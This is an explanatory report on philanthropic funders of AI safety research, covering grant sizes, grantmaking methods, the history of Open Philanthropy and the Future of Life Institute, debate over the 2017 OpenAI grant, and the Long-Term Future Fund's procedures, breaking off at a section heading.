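# The philanthropic funders of AI safety research: what they support and how they award grants

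## What AI safety funders pay for, and how large they are

AI safety research is technical, policy and field-building work intended to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and governments run some programmes, but other work depends largely on philanthropy. A few wealthy donors supply the money, and grantmakers distribute it. Grantmakers are people or organisations that decide which projects to fund, or advise a donor on that decision. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

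### What the money buys

A technical lab's main running costs are salaries and compute, the processing power researchers use to train and test AI models. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its grantmakers encourage their strongest grantees to ask for more of both. The grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Labs often draw on several funders at once. The research institute FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and lists five principal supporters in its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

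Training programmes bring new people into the field. In 2019 Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. By its own count, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS admits 4–7% of applicants, so some of those alumni would probably have entered the field without it.

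Policy grants pay for legal analysis, advocacy and contact between governments. The Astralis Foundation, which works from the UK and Sweden, supports the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, prioritizes efforts to restrict AI, such as liability laws and off-switches, according to Manifund's directory, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

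Funders also give money to organisations that are new or do not exist yet. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In August 2023, four people with budgets on the Manifund platform gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations, presents Timaeus as proof that its method works. But Manifund chose this example after it had succeeded, so it does not show how often small early grants succeed.

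A funder can tie a grant to one project or give general support, which the organisation can spend as it chooses. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, $25.6 million in general support to last three years.

### Who holds the money and who decides

A donor who provides the money doesn't have to choose the projects. Tuna and Moskovitz, for example, rely on Coefficient's staff to find and investigate most of the projects they fund. A donor adviser recommends grants to its wealthy clients, who make the final decision. Longview Philanthropy mainly works this way and seeks clients who give at least $1 million a year. A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and one team spends it under a single remit. Astralis, which draws on well over a dozen donors across several countries, runs a pooled fund called Shared Horizons.

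A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and decides which grants to make from it. Manifund, where applicants post their proposals publicly, has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 a grant.

One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. Coefficient is the grantmaker for Good Ventures and also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, according to its AI teams' May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Longview does advisory work and also manages its own funds.

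### How funders find projects

Funders use five main ways of giving:

- Proactive grantmaking: the funder looks for grantees, or helps create them. Astralis, for example, takes no unsolicited requests.
- Request for proposals (RFP): a public call names the topics, the grant sizes and usually a deadline. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners issued one in 2026 for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, with awards of up to $1 million.
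- Rolling application: the funder has no deadline and judges proposals as they arrive. BlueDot makes its Rapid Grants, of up to $20,000, in this way.
- Grant round: evaluators judge all the applications received by one date against one budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn finances, closed its 2026 Main Round on 22 April and recommended 115 grants from it.
- Prize: the funder pays for a result after someone has achieved it. SFF offers $5–20 million for starting inspections between rival AI labs.

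These methods differ greatly in the staff time they need. Coefficient's recruiting post distinguishes "opportunistic" grantmaking, in which staff respond to applications, from "active" grantmaking, in which they identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder for a project to fill it, and help the founder start. Active grantmaking takes far more work per dollar than responding to an application or renewing an old grant. Coefficient closed one of its RFPs to free staff for active grantmaking, because good applications had not arrived for many of the gaps its staff saw. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) combines the two approaches by pairing a public call for founders with a list of initiatives that Coefficient wants to fund.

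### The main funders by size

Manifund's 1 November 2026 edition has the fullest comparison of funders. The staff column lists the estimated number of full-time positions devoted to AI safety, and a dash means Manifund has no figure.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
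| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with its own funds | $60M | — | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that finds most grantees itself | $30M | — | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | — | — | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
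| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders, new in 2026 | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | ~$15M | — | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | $0 | 0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | — | — | ~$10M | 2 |
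| Manifund | Public funding platform with regrantors | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small-grants fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, and Coefficient gave 72% of it. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share drops to 54%, even though its own giving more than doubles, because the OpenAI Foundation and several smaller funders arrive or expand that year. Missing figures slightly exaggerate the fall in Coefficient's share. Astralis has no figure for 2025, but it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that probably belongs in the 2025 total.

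Counting by grantmaker also hides how few donors supply the money. Moskovitz funded $29.0 million of the grants in SFF's 2026 Main Round, and he was to contribute about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that much of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies would affect several grantmakers in the table at once.

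A funder's average grant roughly indicates whom it serves. Coefficient's mean grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, which suits an established organisation or a large new one. The mean was $390,000 at SFF and $370,000 at Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research. It was $58,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, which the table lists under its successor's name, and $41,000 per project at Manifund. BlueDot's 1,276 grants up to 1 November 2026 averaged about $7,000, and its Rapid Grants alone about $3,000. A person who needs three months' living costs and a lab that needs a computing cluster therefore have almost no funders in common, though grant sizes can vary widely within a single funder. Coefficient's range from $12,000 to $160 million. Some newer funders chose their grant sizes with this gap in mind. The founders of grantmaking.ai, a platform that ran a $1 million round in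 2026, set a range of $5,000 to $50,000 because they believed big funders could not serve it, as they argued in *We're building grantmaking.ai*.

The staff figures can't be divided this way. Manifund counts 75 positions at Coefficient, including a share of its operations and communications staff. Its count of ten for SFF excludes the twelve part-time evaluators who judged SFF's 2026 applications.

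### Why the totals are uncertain

Coefficient Giving has three totals for 2025, each covering a different range of work. The $409 million in the table combines $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, both taken from its public grants lists. In September 2026, Coefficient reported commitments of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building. In a March 2026 letter, its CEO reported $157 million for the technical safety team only. Using $351 million instead of $409 million lowers Coefficient's share of the 2025 total from 72% to 69%.

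Money that passes from one funder to another can be counted twice. AISTOF made $1.75 million in grants through Manifund in 2025, equal to almost 30% of the $5.9 million Manifund reports for that year. Any part of Coefficient's $25.6 million that BlueDot passes on as grants would also appear in both rows. Manifund expects this double counting to make little difference to the overall picture. That is right for the total, since most of it comes from Coefficient, but the smaller rows can include a substantial share of money already counted in other rows.

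Public lists also lag behind decisions. Coefficient adds grants under earlier dates and seems to move others between years or categories, since the 2025 figure for its catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September 2026. Some grants are missing. Coefficient announced the $160 million for Resolution in July, but its database still had no entry for it at the start of November. According to the CEO's letter, the technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the public list for the whole AI fund has 189.

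Multi-year grants also distort annual totals. A total of commitments counts all of Epoch AI's $68 million grant in the year it was approved, although the grant works out at about $23 million a year. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so a few approvals falling just before or after New Year could change an annual figure considerably. For the GTR fund, Manifund's table includes only one year's portion of the €50 million Beckers pledged over three to seven years, so the fund's row is counted differently from Coefficient's.

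That column also mixes promised money with money already paid. SFF's $64 million is the sum it expects to distribute after its Main Round, and it has withdrawn one recommendation since announcing the results. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, which starts from more than $130 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising in June. The Foundation had not published a list of those grants by November. By late September, it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, most of which are outside AI safety, and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites.

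When funders publish no figures, compilers have to guess, and their guesses change quickly. Between its summer 2026 edition and November, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* cut its estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million and raised its estimates for SFF from $30 million to $64 million and for Lightcone Commons from $20 million to $45 million. The first Longview estimate came from doubling the rise in a running total on its website, which went from $89 million to $266 million in half a year. The second was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and it may prove too low if the website total was accurate. Using the $350 million estimate for Longview would lower Coefficient's expected share for 2026 to 50%, while counting only $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation would raise it to 58%.

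Manifund's database of individual grants, *Trace*, has similar limits. AI assigns most of its cause labels, and the compilers fill gaps with estimates that they mark as such. For AISTOF, they itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million. *Announcing Trace* reported in August 2026 that the database listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding. By 1 November it listed $3.5 billion, so the total still depends on how much the compilers have found.

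### What lies outside the count

Many foundations fund work on AI and society that isn't aimed at severe harm from advanced systems. The largest joint effort is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. They pledged $500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic or Astralis expected to give in 2026. The table omits Humanity AI because its examples under security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Some members do fund work on severe harm individually. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page lists $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues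 on AI Safety, meetings at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI.

Government programmes are also excluded, although philanthropists sometimes contribute to them. AI Forge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on interpreting and controlling AI. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI.

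The table also leaves out the safety teams that AI companies pay from their own revenue and investment, and most of what companies give to outsiders. One omitted gift is the computing power that Nvidia promised to UK researchers over five years, which Nvidia valued at $250 million. The table does include the OpenAI Foundation because it makes grants, although its wealth is a stake in one of the companies whose products the research examines. Personal gifts from AI company staff have barely begun. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

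## Private patrons and Open Philanthropy, 2000 to 2024

For its first fifteen years, AI safety research depended largely on a few wealthy donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for its early work. In 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute, and he gave more than $1 million over the following decade. Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and became a regular donor.

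The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, inside a research school endowed by the computing author James Martin. FHI studied several threats to human survival, including AI, until Oxford closed it in April 2024. Tallinn helped start a similar centre at Cambridge in 2012.

These patrons issued no calls for proposals. A donor read the work, met the founder and decided whether to give. That suited small institutes with unusual ideas, but a computer scientist in an ordinary university department had nowhere to apply.

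### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark founded with three others in 2014, ran the first open grant competition in the field. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading researchers from universities and companies signed it. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, and FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants.

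The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered $100,000–500,000 for research projects of up to three years and $500,000–1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It wanted to fund research that would otherwise not be done, and warned that projects well suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for US National Science Foundation funding. Universities could take at most 15% for overheads.

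Applicants first sent a summary of 300–500 words, a short budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre). Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) dates the call to 22 January and the announcement of the awards to 1 July, a little over five months later. Grantees began receiving their money in September.

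Nearly 300 teams applied, and the 37 winners shared about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University won funding to study how an AI system can detect a situation unlike anything its designers anticipated and then act cautiously. Paul Christiano proposed systems that predict what a human operator would have done, so that the operator doesn't have to take part in every decision. Other winners studied autonomous weapons, AI's economic effects and how machines can learn human preferences. Some awards were small by later standards. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, received $49,310, which paid for a part-time researcher for about a year (Grace 2015, *New funding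 for AI Impacts*).

The seventh million came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,186,000 after its staff read the first-round applications and decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. Musk had required FLI to spend his gift at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so FLI could not use its whole budget if it chose many short projects. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how staff used the grant to cover the shortfall and persuaded other applicants to spread their budgets over more years.

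Open Philanthropy praised the reviewers' choices but found faults in the process. The first round drew far fewer very strong proposals than FLI's polling of reviewers had implied. FLI's call for proposals had given $100,000 as roughly the minimum for a project, but FLI later told finalists that requests below that amount were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the award seemed too small to justify the work of applying, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy staff thought these withdrawals might partly explain why so few winning projects involved deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

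Two years later the results were mixed. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) cites FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy's grant, and six of those were going fairly well. All these judgements rested on brief reviews by people close to the competition. Staff also became more worried that researchers could relabel work they would have done anyway as safety research, which is a risk in any open call.

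### The Future of Life Institute since 2015

FLI made ten more grants in a 2018 round on the safety of artificial general intelligence. It was still a small charity in 2020, with revenue of about $482,000. In 2021 a donation from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, transformed its finances. Revenue that year was $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch's profile, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The gift had no conditions and became an endowment. Donors have no part in FLI's decisions, except for Tallinn, who sits on its board, according to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The endowment also frees FLI from constant fundraising. In 2025 it raised little and covered its shortfall from these reserves, according to its accounts.

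FLI used the new money to begin funding people as well as projects. From 2021 it offered fellowships to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on technical AI safety, and in 2024 it added a doctoral fellowship on US-China relations over AI. All are now closed to new applicants. Manifund reports that FLI skipped the autumn 2026 intake for its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme.

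FLI's recent institutional grants differ greatly from the academic research it funded in 2015. Its page for 2025 lists eight grants totalling $7.08 million, by Manifund's count. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does research and advocacy, received $2.3 million. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records $1.95 million in general support for that association. HITRECORD, a media company, received $1 million to make films and online content about AI risk. The five smaller grants include support for a religious initiative in Utah, a project on AI and family life, and a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* leaves out awards made through calls for proposals, so these eight grants are not all of FLI's giving for the year.

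The Future of Life Institute no longer considers unsolicited requests, and its *Grantmaking work* tells applicants to wait for a call or contest. At the start of November 2026 its only open programme was for people who make digital content about AI safety, so technical researchers like those who won in 2015 could not apply.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Most people had advised Tuna and Moskovitz to give to whatever they felt passionate about. That advice "didn't get us very far", Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Staff instead spent several years from 2012 comparing causes. A speaker for Open Philanthropy (2017) said that 2016 was the first year of giving at a high level, with over $100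 million in grants. Staff compared causes by three tests:

- Importance: how much good is at stake if the problem is solved, or how much harm if it isn't.
- Neglectedness: how little money and attention the problem already receives.
- Tractability: how likely it is that more money would bring progress.

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015. It considered the problem important because AI systems might match people at a wide range of mental tasks within the century, with great benefits and possibly catastrophic accidents or misuse. The problem was clearly neglected, because FLI's competition that year was the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on it. The case for tractability was weaker, because the research might contribute nothing useful, which Open Philanthropy's account of the FLI grant called the main risk for both the grant and the whole field.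 Tuna warns that a problem may be neglected because it is hard, so staff look for people with the right expertise, a credible explanation of how the work would help, and signs that partial progress is possible.

A funder can accept a high chance of failure if success would matter enough. Karnofsky called this "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay. Suppose two grants cost the same. One is certain to produce 10 units of benefit, and the other has a 2% chance of producing 1,000 units and otherwise produces nothing. The risky grant's expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the benefit, is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, twice that of the safe grant. A funder who makes fifty of these risky grants can expect 1,000 units in total, but there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all fifty fail.

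The method's weakness is that nobody can measure the 2% chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5%, the risky grant is worth only 5 units, half as much as the safe one. The chance of fifty failures in a row is then 78%, only about twice what it is at 2%. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence about whether the funder's estimates were good or bad. This makes the staff's judgement very important but very hard to check. Tuna's answer is to invest heavily in expert grantmakers and trust them. She cites the research behind the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution as speculative gifts that made up for a great many failures, but those examples are famous because they succeeded.

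### From first contact to renewal

Open Philanthropy's early write-ups show what a staff-led investigation involved. The details varied with the grant, but the usual course was this:

1. **First contact.** Either side could begin. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a proposal for a much broader partnership. With FLI, staff followed the competition from the day of its announcement, in case good applications needed more money.
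2. **Investigation.** One member of staff, the grant investigator, led the work. For OpenAI this meant visits to its office, talks with its leaders and with other labs and safety groups, and advice from outside technical advisers. For FLI, staff read applications and interviewed applicants and academics.
3. **The case for the grant.** Staff asked what the money would add. They checked whether someone else would pay, and wrote down the main risks and their own reservations.
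4. **Recommendation.** Open Philanthropy recommended a sum and a term, and the donor made the grant. It sometimes told the recipient its likely decision early. FLI learned in May 2015 that it could expect at least $1 million, which helped it plan its second round.
5. **Publication.** For many grants, Open Philanthropy published its reasons, its doubts and any personal ties between its staff and the grantee. The grantee could review the page first.
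6. **Follow-up and renewal.** Staff planned informal yearly reviews of the OpenAI grant and a deeper one after three years. They set the questions in advance, including whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did.

This gave a grantee much more contact with the funder than a competition would, but it also took a lot of staff time. Howie Lempel, who led the FLI investigation, later believed the work had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his own time.

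Close contact also created conflicts of interest. A grantee wants to help the funder choose well but also wants to receive funding. Open Philanthropy felt that this tension had sometimes kept FLI from pointing out problems clearly. Personal ties were common because the field was small. Two of the proposals to FLI came from MIRI, whose executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

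### The defining grants

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $1,186,000 | More winners in the research competition |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | Launch of an academic centre under Stuart Russell |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support and a partnership, over three years |
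| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | General support over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million | Launch of a think tank, over five years |

Open Philanthropy's staff changed their minds between the two MIRI grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the first grant was kept small because of strong reservations about MIRI's mathematical approach to AI safety. The renewal raised the yearly sum from $500,000 to $1.25 million. By then, a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy was also making more AI grants, so funding an approach it doubted was a smaller part of its AI grantmaking.

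Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI, and that the money was secondary. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, planned to visit about once a week, and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. He expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups working only on risk. It named DeepMind as the only other organisation that clearly fitted its description. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario and with Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

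The largest of these grants funded policy work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in Washington in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence services' research agency. Open Philanthropy expected AI to become a major security question for governments and wanted officials to have technically informed, nonpartisan advice. Because the grant ran for five years, CSET could hire specialists before it had a track record to show other donors.

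By the middle of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $307 million to AI safety. SFF had given about $30 million, the Long-Term Future Fund about $8 million, and the FTX Future Fund roughly $32 million before it collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy thus accounted for about 80% of the four funders' total. Its share was lower in 2022, when it gave $73 million, or 62% of the total, because the FTX money arrived that year. Some of the FTX grants were probably never paid in full, so Open Philanthropy's true share may have been higher.

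Estimates of this kind depend on what counts as AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million, which cannot have included the OpenAI grant of $10 million a year. Other funders had grown by 2024. Manifund's figures put SFF's funding at $41 million across all its causes that year, and imply that Longview directed at most about $30 million to AI safety. Open Philanthropy was still the largest funder by a wide margin, but its lead over the next largest was smaller than before 2022.

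### Was the OpenAI grant a mistake?

Critics objected within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, argued that OpenAI presented ordinary AI development as a path to safety and so drew attention and money away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. He expected this to make fundraising harder for safety organisations. He also saw the grant as the purchase of a board seat, and discussed the price in a second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). The grant was out of proportion to the rest of the portfolio, at 12 times the 2016 MIRI grant and the 2017 FHI grant combined.

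The fundraising prediction was wrong, since MIRI's own grant rose later the same year and funding for independent safety research grew many times over in the following decade. Funding might have grown faster without OpenAI, but OpenAI's products did more than any safety group to convince donors that advanced AI was close.

A more serious charge is that the grant helped to build a company that sped up a dangerous race. In a comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant replies that critics wrongly assume OpenAI needed the money to exist. He says Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, offered Open Philanthropy a chance to join in and would have accepted a refusal. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In March 2024 it said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30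 million was therefore a little over a fifth of the donations, a substantial share but probably not enough to decide whether OpenAI survived. It was also much smaller than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

But if this defence is right and Altman would have been content without the grant, OpenAI had little reason to give much in return for it, and the whole case for the grant rested on what the partnership would achieve. The same commenter says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but concedes that it is very hard to show what difference one director made.

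The questions Open Philanthropy asked in 2017 are a fairer test of its partnership with OpenAI than hindsight about OpenAI's success. It asked whether OpenAI would remain one of the few leading labs, which it clearly has. It also asked how closely it would agree with OpenAI's leaders on risk. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Helen Toner, a CSET director who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, was among the board members who voted to remove him and then lost their seats. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021. The most important question was whether the partnership would change what OpenAI did, and there is little public evidence that it did. Open Philanthropy correctly judged that OpenAI would matter, but it overestimated how much influence a minority seat would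 bring.

### Dependence on one donor

When one donor supplies most of a field's money, a project that the donor rejects may have no other source of funding. Researchers may also shape their plans to suit the donor's staff, or keep their criticisms to themselves. Open Philanthropy acknowledged part of this problem in 2017, when it wrote that it often hesitated to supply too high a proportion of any organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at its other AI grantees than at OpenAI.

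In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. They included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, some right-of-centre policy groups, and parts of the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum where many alignment researchers publish, lost its largest source of funding. Outside AI, the withdrawal affected work on wild animals and invertebrates. Moskovitz cited damage to his reputation and the attention that contentious grants demanded of him, and said that he was not short of money.

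Open Philanthropy's defenders can point to grants that went against its own preferences. It funded MIRI while doubting MIRI's research, and it valued the FLI competition for the variety of the winners' approaches. Any donor may also stop giving, and much of the field would not have existed without Open Philanthropy. Staff could still recommend the areas it had stopped funding to other donors, and some money did follow. Longview, for example, has run a private fund for work on digital minds. Moskovitz also indirectly funded one group he had stopped supporting, through his contribution to Lightcone Commons in 2026.

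The withdrawal nevertheless confirms an important part of the criticism. Tuna describes an organisation in which the people who know most about a subject set the direction, but here the donor's concerns overrode theirs. The three tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability did not decide the matter, and if anything an area became more neglected when Good Ventures left it. There is much less evidence that the core of technical safety research narrowed. Good Ventures kept funding that work, and the areas it abandoned were mostly peripheral to it. Grant lists cannot settle the question, though, because they omit proposals that people decided not to write.

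Open Philanthropy's longer-term response was to find more donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, across all its causes, and that November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark the change. Having more donors makes the field less dependent on one couple's fortune and preferences, but it does less to widen the range of opinion about what deserves money as long as the same staff advise all of them.

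## The Long-Term Future Fund and small grants by open application, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 to 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took applications from people who needed small grants, such as a graduate who might need only $30,000 to try alignment research for six months. Few foundations will investigate a grant that small as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy investigated its large ones. The LTFF began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, and was one of the EA Funds, which pool donations from the public. It could fund any project that might improve humanity's long-term future, including work on pandemics, but in its last years most of its grants concerned AI.

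In the year to March 2023 the fund's average grant was $34,600. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was $1.8 million. To give away that much in grants of the LTFF's average size, a grantmaker would have to make 52 grants and read about 170 applications. One of the LTFF's managers wrote in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while others took applications only at certain times or expected a long track record.

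Many applicants were between career stages. More than two-thirds of the scholars in each MATS cohort usually applied to the LTFF, whose grants let them continue their research while they looked for jobs. The same manager wanted some researchers to have funding from outside the AI companies, because people who hope to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. The fund also supported odd or contentious projects that might embarrass a larger donor. One reader replied that the fund was still too cautious about its reputation.

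### From application to payment

At first the fund awarded grants in rounds. In early 2019 it took applications for about a month, then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two more weeks. The managers voted independently and discussed the results until they agreed on a list, according to the fund's report on that round, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019).

Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with rolling applications. The announcement, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that she believed the change had greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that no other funder would have seen.

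One manager, the principal investigator, took charge of each application, weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) explains that the scores were precise only near that threshold. Managers were mainly judging whether a project would pass, so they didn't spend time separating very good applications from excellent ones.

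Because the fund averages its managers' scores, one manager's enthusiasm can get a grant approved even if the others score it below the threshold. With a threshold of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and pass, while three scores of 2.8 fail. The managers wanted this because they thought one person's strong excitement was a better sign of a possible big success than mild approval from everyone. A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, passed in this way. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers doubted that it met the threshold. Some worried that the group was running too many projects and that weak websites would put newcomers off. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe the disagreement and the vote that settled it.

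Fund manager Oliver Habryka calculated stipends by starting from what the applicant could earn in industry and subtracting 30%. He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that employers usually pay. The fund's parent charity made legal checks before paying.

In its early years the fund published long explanations of its grants. Bergal stopped requiring them when applications overwhelmed the managers, and the fund relied on a public database instead. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting, and 11% of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants the fund did not report. Bergal defended both changes as a way to make more good grants, although they limited what outsiders could learn. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, later became more doubtful about anonymous grants, since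 some grantees may ask for privacy only because having their funder known is inconvenient.

### A threshold that moved with donations

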